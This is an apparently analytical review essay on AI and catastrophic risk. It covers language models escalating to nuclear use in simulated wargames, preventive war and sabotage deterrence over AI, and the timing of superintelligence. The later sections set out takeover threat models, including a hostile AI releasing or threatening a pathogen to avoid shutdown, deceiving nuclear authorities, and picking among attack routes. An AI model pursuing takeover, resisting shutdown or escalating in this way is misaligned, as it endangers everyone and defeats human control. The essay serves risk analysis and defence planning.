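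Rendall and colleagues call AI a potent tool for undermining cyber defences, but say it could also improve them. In February 2022, just before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network disrupted internet access and critical infrastructure across the country. The EU, the UK and the US attributed it to Russia. The attack shows why an attacker would want to disrupt communications at the start of a war, but it isn't evidence about what AI adds to that threat. Viasat is also a commercial network, and governments presumably protect nuclear command far more heavily.

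The best example of false information comes from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which brought a wave of AI-generated content. According to an analysis that Wan quotes, such disinformation campaigns aim to push both governments towards more belligerent positions. Nobody seems to have measured whether this content changed any decision in Delhi or Islamabad, and the conflict ended without nuclear use. Governments have their own intelligence, so a fake video is unlikely to convince them that missiles are in the air. It could more easily inflame the public and make it politically harder for leaders to back down, even if they know the video is fake.

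### Language models in simulated crises

Because researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, they test how language models act in simulated ones. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play wargames among invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

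*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

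At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached a strategic threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
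| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to time pressure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that shows restraint in one test will show it in another.

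In a much larger test, models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models scenarios written by experts in international relations, asked each model to recommend one of several actions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

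GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because Payne measured nuclear use per game, while Jensen and colleagues measured it per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or more than 30 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half the games would include some. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models had an opponent to beat and some scenarios pushed them to act. Claude, for example, justified one strategic threat by citing the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again".

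Other changes in presentation also affect models' answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* found that models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The two countries have different nuclear policies, so this difference isn't necessarily bias. A change that comes from language alone is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. It also found that several models refuse to discuss nuclear use when asked directly but will play it as a move in an academic game.

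We can't tell from these games how likely a government is to start a nuclear war. As Payne says, nobody proposes to let a language model make that decision. Real leaders have advisers, allies and a way to call the other side, and they and their families could die. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to people, so we don't know whether human players would have been more restrained. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the US and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options.

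The experiments are more informative about AI as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked only once couldn't tell that the next answer might be different. A military could reduce this problem by asking repeatedly. Its own system, with its own instructions and documents, might also behave differently from the models in the study, so the military would have to test it.

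### War over AI itself

AI could be the reason for a conflict, as well as a tool in conflicts about something else. If a government believes that a rival is about to build AI that would give the rival a lasting, decisive advantage, it may prefer to fight now rather than from a much weaker position later. States have started preventive wars over similar fears.

AI could make this kind of miscalculation more likely because AI capability is hard to measure. An intelligence agency can count missiles but has no comparable way to assess AI, so two governments could each believe that they would win. Taiwan adds to the risk because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status was already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

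Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. An attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop computer research that looks harmless. But the United States did accept a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger would be greatest if a government could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

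Another of their reasons, that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, has become less convincing. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and in September 2026 it agreed with China to hold a dialogue under that name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The idea is no longer obscure, although a government can adopt the term without believing everything AI researchers say about it.

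This creates a difficult trade-off for AI safety work. Rendall and colleagues observe that complacency about superintelligence leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but may also make preventive war less likely. Convincing governments that superintelligence is close and would be extremely powerful could therefore reduce the risk of losing control but raise the risk of war. The effect on war would probably depend on what else governments believed. A government has a motive to attack if it thinks the winner of the race will dominate the world. If it thinks the winner would lose control of the superintelligence, it has more reason to seek an agreement, though it might still attack if it thought no agreement would hold.

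### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, so that none attempts one. States could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already roughly describes the position of the leading powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres away from cities and spell out how they would escalate.

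If the threat worked, it would slow the race and leave more time for safety research without anyone having to carry out an attack. The main objection is that states would have to be ready to attack a nuclear-armed rival over something much harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. A bid for dominance might look like ordinary commercial research until very late. If the threshold for attack is vague, a state might cross it by accident, or a nervous rival might attack too early.

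It is also unclear whether the limited forms of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, 2025). If cyberattacks delayed a project by only a few weeks, the rival would have to choose between giving up and bombing a data centre on a nuclear power's territory. The proposal is safest if covert sabotage is effective and both sides know it, but that is hard to establish because states usually keep their cyber capabilities secret.

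Whether the trade is worth making also depends on which disasters one counts. Suppose the policy lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by one percentage point and raises the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by one point. Shulman and Thornley count both as global catastrophes, so by their measure the two effects cancel out. But Ord's estimates imply that only about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes would therefore strongly favour the policy, because it would lower the risk from AI by 1 point and raise the risk from nuclear war by only 0.02 points. That calculation leaves out any harm a nuclear war would do to humanity's chances of surviving other dangers.

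### Commitments to human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the statements, which vary a good deal. The United States said in May 2026 that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia says human judgement plays "a decisive role", and China wants humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" for weapons systems. India promises that decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle.

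The US Defense Department considers a human "in the loop" when a weapon can engage a target only if a person has selected and authorised it. A human is only "on the loop" when the system can act by itself unless a person intervenes. The nuclear powers have not agreed on either definition, and as of July 2026 the major ones were not discussing how to carry out their promises.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the wider military use of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account doesn't mention nuclear weapons, which Xi and Joe Biden had addressed explicitly in 2024, but it does cover conventional operations, which could lead to a nuclear crisis.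 Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Binding rules look some way off. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same month with an agreement that opposition from the United States and Russia had weakened, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The talks aren't about nuclear command, but they suggest that a treaty on it would be hard to agree on.

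The commitments mainly protect against a machine that launches by itself, so most of the mechanisms above remain even if every state keeps its commitment. A president who personally orders a launch after a false warning from an AI system has complied, as has one who launches early for fear that AI has exposed the country's submarines.

States have an incentive to automate control of their nuclear weapons. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz on how people respond to nuclear threats, suggesting that a threat may be more believable if an automated system backs it, because leaders then have less power to change their minds. A state could benefit from seeming to have given up control even if it hadn't. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since limits on software are much harder to verify than limits on missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists verification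 among the difficulties with international limits on AI, and suggests that states manage the risk partly by restricting themselves. Such restrictions go against the incentive to automate.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could help monitor arms control agreements, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes possible gains in the safe handling, planning and maintenance of nuclear forces. But New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, so there is little for AI to monitor until governments negotiate a replacement. A system that counts mobile launchers for a treaty could also help an attacker target them, so whether it made war less likely would depend on who had access to the data and how quickly.

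### How the evidence compares with biology

Nobody appears to have published anything on nuclear war like the randomised trials or the expert survey on biological risk. The crisis simulations are closer to the biology tests in which a model answers questions by itself. Those tests poorly predicted what beginners could achieve in a laboratory, and a model's behaviour in a game may predict its effect on a government equally poorly.

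Researchers could close part of this gap by running a crisis exercise with military officers or former officials. They could give an AI adviser to a random half of the teams, then compare how often each group escalated, how long they took and how many false warnings they caught. Jensen and colleagues call for something similar, with expert answers as a baseline and studies of people and models working together. No lives would be at stake in the exercise, but the laboratory trials also used harmless stand-ins for the real task.

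Conditional forecasts would be easier to get. A survey could ask experts for the chance of nuclear war in a given year, and then for the chance if, for example, a major power adopted AI for early warning or a rival seemed close to superintelligence. The answers would be opinions, as they were for biology, but they would at least show which of the conceivable mechanisms experts take seriously.

Without such figures, a funder can't even roughly estimate the interaction between AI and nuclear risk. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 5%, as Ord estimates, AI would add half a percentage point if it raised the risk by a tenth, and 5 points if it doubled it. The published evidence doesn't rule out either increase, or a reduction. This makes it hard to justify a project whose whole value comes from AI's effect on nuclear war. It is easier to justify one that would also be useful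 without AI, such as giving leaders more time to decide whether to retaliate.

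## Could AI lower the other risks, and is that a reason to build it sooner?

A superintelligent AI that reliably did what people intended might end most of the other dangers. It could help governments avoid wars and help doctors stop a new pathogen before it spread. If so, delaying AI to make it safer would leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery could kill the patient at once. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but each day of waiting carries a small risk of death.

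### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as the risk of war between nuclear-armed countries, comes from being in a dangerous situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk (Bostrom calls it a "step risk") comes from moving to a new situation, such as launching the first superintelligent AI. Waiting adds to state risk. It doesn't automatically change a transition risk, but it can give people time to reduce it.

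Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives a rule for when to stop waiting. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all background risk, that a failed one ends humanity, and that nothing else matters. The chance of survival is then the chance of reaching the launch date multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

survival = S(t) × (1 − r(t))

Here S(t) is the chance that humanity lasts until year t, and r(t) is the transition risk in that year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than background risk lowers S(t).

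Suppose the transition risk is 10%, Ord's figure for AI, and that safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current value each year, which is an invented rate. The best delay depends heavily on the background risk:

| Yearly background risk | Survival if launched now | Survival after a one-year delay | Best delay | Survival with the best delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% | 90% | 91.0% | 34 years | 98.7% |
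| 0.2% | 90% | 90.8% | 16 years | 95.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 90.1% | 1 year | 90.1% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 88.7% | none | 90% |

Launching at once is best only if the background risk is above about 1.1% a year. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Together these come to about 3.4%, or an average of roughly 0.03% a year, which is far below that threshold. On those figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk from AI by only 0.04 percentage points.

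The 1.0% yearly risk in Righetti's main scenario is the chance of an epidemic that humanity would survive, so weighing it directly against the probability of extinction would be a mistake, even though it looks close to the break-even point.

The rate of safety progress matters as much as the background risk. If waiting didn't make AI safer, any background risk would make it best to launch immediately.

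Binder also points out that some actors have reason to be less patient than humanity as a whole. A government that feared nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1%. By the rule above, it would launch an AI once the risk from it fell to about 9%, whereas humanity should wait until the risk fell to about 0.3%. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 8% could therefore backfire, by prompting the government to launch while the risk was still far too high for everyone else. The government would probably have launched eventually anyway, so the amount of harm would depend on what others could have achieved in the meantime.

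### Deaths from old age and disease

Bostrom's 2026 paper is much more favourable to speed. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone would raise life expectancy whenever

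(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

When Bostrom allows for delay, the best wait is usually less than ten years, unless AI starts out very dangerous and safety research makes slow progress. Very fast progress favours an earlier launch because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves too little. Bostrom finds that people should wait longer if they are averse to risk, and launch sooner if life after a successful launch would be much better.

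An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year (last row of the table), more than 70 times the yearly average from Ord's estimates. Nearly all the urgency in Bostrom's result therefore comes from ageing and disease, so the result gives little reason to hurry to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Bostrom leaves the question of what would be best for future generations to later work. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* objects to the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position it calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't imply particular policies on its own.

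In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about how quickly extra income loses value, people should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. At a 2% yearly risk, they shouldn't use the AI at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that tolerance for extinction risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value.

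In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble. The more cautious people would accept an extinction risk of only about 2% to 5% for faster growth alone, but 25% to 30% if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. Longer lives compensate for extinction risk much better than higher incomes do, because the death rate and extinction risk both affect people's chance of staying alive. Preventing other catastrophes would also lower people's chance of dying, but by Ord's figures the reduction would be about a fifteenth as large as the fall in the death rate that Jones assumes.

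Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting, so the results address whether to accept the gamble but don't show that it is better to take it early. The models also treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would also prevent all future generations, should accept less risk.

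### Biological risk may rise before it falls

The calculation in the table assumes that the background risk stays constant until the launch. The forum essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will raise that risk before lowering it. Nobody knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but general progress in biology would bring that knowledge closer, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. If AI fits a century of science into ten years, knowledge that might otherwise have arrived in the 2120s could arrive by 2036.

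The author accepts that superintelligence could eventually end the danger. But to do so it would have to stop everyone from misusing the new knowledge, which the author thinks would require control over nearly all of science and, in effect, the world. The period of raised biological risk would then be short only if AI went quickly from speeding up research to being in control, which would leave little time to make sure it was aligned. So biological risk would be lowest in the futures where the risk of an AI takeover is highest. A slower transition would give people more time to work on alignment, but would expose them to dangerous biology for longer.

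This is a good objection to treating AI as a quick remedy for biological risk. It is weaker as evidence that AI raises total risk, because the essay concedes that the risk in 2036 with AI-accelerated progress might be no higher than in 2126 without AI. If the knowledge is coming anyway, AI mainly brings the danger forward, which leaves people less time to identify threats, pass laws and build defences. How harmful that is depends on whether AI speeds up those preparations too.

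One commenter replies that the essay accounts for AI speeding up biology but not the means of managing it. Another points to computer security, where defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model can find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. Biology is a harder case because a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, while a software company can send out a repair within hours. A third commenter, otherwise critical of the essay, thinks defenders have a lasting advantage in computer security but sees no reason to assume the same in biology.

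Another reply is that AI can be steered as well as sped up or slowed down. Developers could collect data and train models for defensive uses, such as monitoring for outbreaks, and governments could use AI to spot dangerous developments early. The commenter who proposes this expects it to give us a lot more time, though not an unlimited amount, and suggests narrow systems with checks on their use because better surveillance is itself dangerous. This seems the strongest of the replies. Even if only total control could eliminate biological risk, much weaker measures could reduce it, and some of them, such as cleaner indoor air, don't require more advanced AI.

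### Faster growth and total risk

Economists have studied the more general question of whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the risk falls towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a chance of lasting, faster progress lowers the total risk. If the risk falls towards zero too slowly to give humanity that chance, a permanent speed-up can sometimes make survival possible. If it never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast progress is. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk leads to catastrophe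 eventually if it stays constant.

In a second model, people care less about extra consumption and more about survival as they get richer, so a sensible government spends a growing share of income on safety. This spending eventually brings the yearly risk down after an initial rise, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in economics. In their illustration, the current risk is 0.1% a year and the long-run chance of survival is 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it avoids just ten years of a fairly low risk.

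These results apply to state risk. For transition risk, the effect of speed depends on whether going faster makes each new step more dangerous. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same because the risky period lasts half as long, but if the yearly risk more than doubles, the total rises. AI could easily fit the second case, since a company that releases AI models twice as often has less time to test each one. In the model, good policy makes speed less dangerous, partly because one safety measure can cover several risky projects. For example, one wastewater monitoring system can detect leaks from many laboratories.

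Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results also assume that progress speeds up evenly. In one of their examples, protective measures improve at a fixed pace while risky technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero. This is close to the forum essay's scenario, where AI speeds up biology but people still have to negotiate laws and build vaccine factories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

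The models also assume that governments respond sensibly to risk, at least where policy strengthens the case for speed. One objection, raised in a discussion of the 2019 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they become. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the balance between speed and safety in AI depends on market structure and institutions. A model with a single planner leaves out rivals, so it can make faster progress look safer than it would be in a race. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their conclusion.

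The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, treats this as an argument against pausing technology. But a positive rate could be lower than the current one, and the rest of the economy could keep growing during a pause in frontier AI. The result is therefore a stronger argument against permanently stopping all progress than against delaying one technology by a few years.

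### What a delay would have to achieve

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI itself. A powerful model could escape human control at any time while it is running (state risk), and each step to a stronger model adds danger (transition risk). Gan's scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In the scenario, AI development at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that humans lose control.

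A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, reduces that chance to 40%. Gan adds up the risk over time as a cumulative hazard, H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386. The research done during the pause reduces this to 0.493, while the wait adds only 0.018 because the early models are much less dangerous than later ones. A background risk of 1% during that year, about thirty times the figure based on Ord, would add 0.01 to H and raise the final probability by less than one percentage point.

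So in this scenario, the value of a pause depends mainly on whether safety research works, and hardly at all on the other catastrophes. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would only add risk. Gan has no direct evidence about whether it works, and instead sets the productivity of the research so that the pause produces the 40% figure, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a somewhat different policy.

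Bostrom favours moving quickly until AI is nearly ready to launch, then pausing for months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most at that stage because they could study the actual system. But Bostrom also warns that near-superintelligent AI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or provoke a major war, so pausing when safety research is most productive could prolong exposure to other risks. Even so, when he assumes double the death rate during this period, the best pause becomes only modestly shorter, because safety improves so quickly at first. An earlier pause would avoid some of the exposure to these risks, but researchers would have only weaker systems to study.

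Longer delays add more background risk. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, the twelve extra years would add about 0.4 percentage points of existential risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at Ord's average rates. If the risk from AI started at 10%, the delay would have to bring it below about 9.6% to be worthwhile, or below about 6.2% if existing AI had already made the background risk ten times higher. Both requirements would be easier to meet if superintelligence removed only part of the background risk, because waiting would then add less risk.

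The requirements could still be hard to meet if the pause went badly. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could do so, including work moving to less careful developers, secret programmes, and conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating. A 12-year pause that let a less careful developer take the lead might not reduce the risk from AI, and a dispute over cheating could raise the risk of nuclear war.

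## Is work on pandemics and nuclear war partly AI safety work?

Some AI safety plans include work on pandemics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists early pandemic detection as a way to prepare society for misuse of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes preparing for biological threats that AI makes worse.

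Whether this overlap makes a project more valuable depends on what people mean by it, and they can mean at least four things. A project might protect against people who misuse AI. It might close off a way for a hostile AI to do harm. It might help keep the world stable enough for governments to manage AI well. Or it might build institutions and skills that AI safety also needs. Few projects do all four, as these rough judgements show:

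| Project | Protects against people misusing AI | Protects against hostile AI | Keeps the world stable | Builds useful institutions and skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respirators | Yes | If it uses an airborne pathogen | In a severe pandemic | Hardly |
| Air disinfection | Yes | If it uses an airborne pathogen | In a severe pandemic | Hardly |
| Outbreak detection | Yes | Gives warning only | In a severe pandemic | Somewhat |
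| Crisis hotlines | Against faked attacks | Against faked attacks | Yes | Somewhat |
| Arms control | Hardly | Slightly | Yes | Yes, especially verification |

### Protection against people who misuse AI

If AI helps someone make a pathogen, anything that stops the pathogen from spreading protects people, even if the AI company's safeguards have failed. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that even the strongest safeguards can't eliminate every threat from such models, so societies need other defences.

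Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a plan for such defences in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. It has four parts:

- **Respirators.** Governments or philanthropists would stockpile reusable rubber masks that filter out about 99% of particles. If the masks also filter exhaled air, two people wearing them reduce what passes between them by a factor of 10,000.
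- **Protected buildings.** Filters, ultraviolet light or germ-killing vapours would give people somewhere safe to take the masks off.
- **Detection.** Routine genetic sequencing of samples such as wastewater would look for any pathogen that was spreading, including one nobody had seen before.
- **Drugs and vaccines.** These would eventually end the emergency, but they take time to develop. The other three parts are there to buy that time.

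*The four pillars*, an EA Forum post about the plan, estimates that the first three parts could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. That includes under $500 million for 30 million respirators, roughly enough for essential workers in the United States. The detection system should pick up a new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1% of people. If infections doubled every three days, that would be about a month before most people had been infected.

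Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about the technology. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, they judged that physical defences were plausible against a fast-spreading pathogen, one that spreads before causing symptoms, and one that persists in the environment. But they assumed that governments would act quickly and that most people would cooperate, so their study doesn't show that the plan would work in practice. A commenter on *The four pillars* doubts that anyone could meet its target of getting masks to essential workers within 24 hours.

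Respirators work equally well whether or not AI helped design the pathogen, so they and AI safeguards are substitutes. A stockpile of vaccine against one known virus could instead complement the safeguards, because the vaccine might fail against a pathogen that someone had altered with AI's help.

Defences might also discourage people from attacking. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Deterrence should work best on attackers who care whether they succeed, such as governments, but it would do nothing to prevent accidents.

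Few nuclear projects protect against misuse in this way, because a person still can't get a warhead with a chatbot's help. The main exception is a hotline between governments. If someone used AI to fake evidence of an attack, leaders could call each other to check. Treaties that limit the number of warheads wouldn't help with that.

### Could a hostile AI use these weapons?

A hostile AI would have an advantage over any human attacker because it can't catch a disease. It might release a pathogen, or threaten to do so to stop people from shutting it down.

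RAND studied whether an AI with the goal of killing everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The team considered pandemics a plausible but difficult route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that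 had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, although mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could.

In every case, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Defenders would therefore have several chances to stop it, most of which have nothing to do with biology.

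By this account, biodefence makes a plausible route to extinction harder, while nuclear disarmament addresses a route that probably wouldn't lead to extinction anyway. Vermeer still recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, along with better pandemic surveillance, to lower the risk of extinction from AI or anything else. Reducing arsenals makes more sense if a nuclear war could leave the survivors vulnerable to a second catastrophe, or if the aim is to prevent mass death short of extinction.

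The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of these dangers, argues in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that RAND had no reason to assume an AI would limit itself to three methods, and that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. For example, the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control could decide later what to do with the survivors.

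The reply also points out that RAND's full report treats as serious the dangers that an AI could deceive the people who have authority over nuclear weapons or gain unauthorised control of the systems. Hotlines could help against deception, and better computer security could help against unauthorised control. Both dangers are worth preventing even if they wouldn't lead to extinction.

Biodefence could do more to stop a hostile AI from causing extinction than to stop it from taking control. Very few weapons could kill everyone, so defending against one of them could make a large difference. Many more could frighten a government into surrendering, so an AI seeking control would have more alternatives if biodefence worked.

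### What if the AI attacks another way?

A pathogen has to infect living things to do harm, but an AI could also attack power grids, banks or communications, or turn people against each other. Good biodefence might therefore only change the AI's plan.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Twelve were specific enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. Two of these were engineered pandemics and one was a large war. The other nine included four cases of human extinction, as well as attacks on infrastructure, economic disruption and manipulation.

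This count covers what people have written about, so it doesn't measure how likely each route is. It may also understate the role of pathogens, because Stix and colleagues classified scenarios by outcome, and a pandemic that killed everyone could count as extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that the most extreme scenarios commonly rely on technologies such as engineered pathogens.

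How much biodefence reduces the risk of AI takeover depends on how easily an AI could switch to another method. Suppose an AI can make only one attempt, and would have a 30% chance of succeeding with a pathogen, 25% with a cyberattack and 20% by manipulating people. It chooses the pathogen. If biodefence makes that impossible, the AI chooses the cyberattack, so the risk falls by only 5 percentage points.

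| Routes closed | AI's best remaining route | Chance of takeover | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Pathogen | 30% | – |
| Pathogen | Cyberattack | 25% | 5 points |
| Cyberattack | Pathogen | 30% | 0 points |
| Both | Manipulation | 20% | 10 points |

These invented figures show why assessing each defence separately is misleading. Cyber defence alone removes no risk, because the AI wasn't going to use a cyberattack, but it removes another 5 points once biodefence is in place. The interaction term is +5, so the two defences are complements.

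If the AI could instead make all three attempts, and their chances were independent, it would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the pathogen route would reduce this by 18 percentage points, to 40%. Biodefence is worth more in this case because the AI would try the other routes anyway, so it can't make up for the loss by switching to them.

Human attackers usually have fewer alternatives than a hostile AI would. If a pathogen is the only way a small group could kill millions of people, preventing it from spreading removes nearly all of that danger. The objection that an attacker could use other routes is therefore much stronger against counting biodefence as protection from hostile AI than against counting it as protection from misuse.

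### Deterrence and delay

One reply is that the AI's second-best plan may be much less reliable. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should try to remove the methods an AI could count on, so that it has to use uncertain ones such as persuading people. Those attempts might fail or reveal what it was doing. Rules on dangerous biological equipment would also hinder terrorists.

An AI that expected an attack to fail might not attack. Snyder-Beattie makes this argument about biodefence in the 80,000 Hours interview, and calls it "deterrence by denial". But he also mentions that an AI might try a very risky strategy. If it expected people to shut it down anyway, it might have little to lose by trying.

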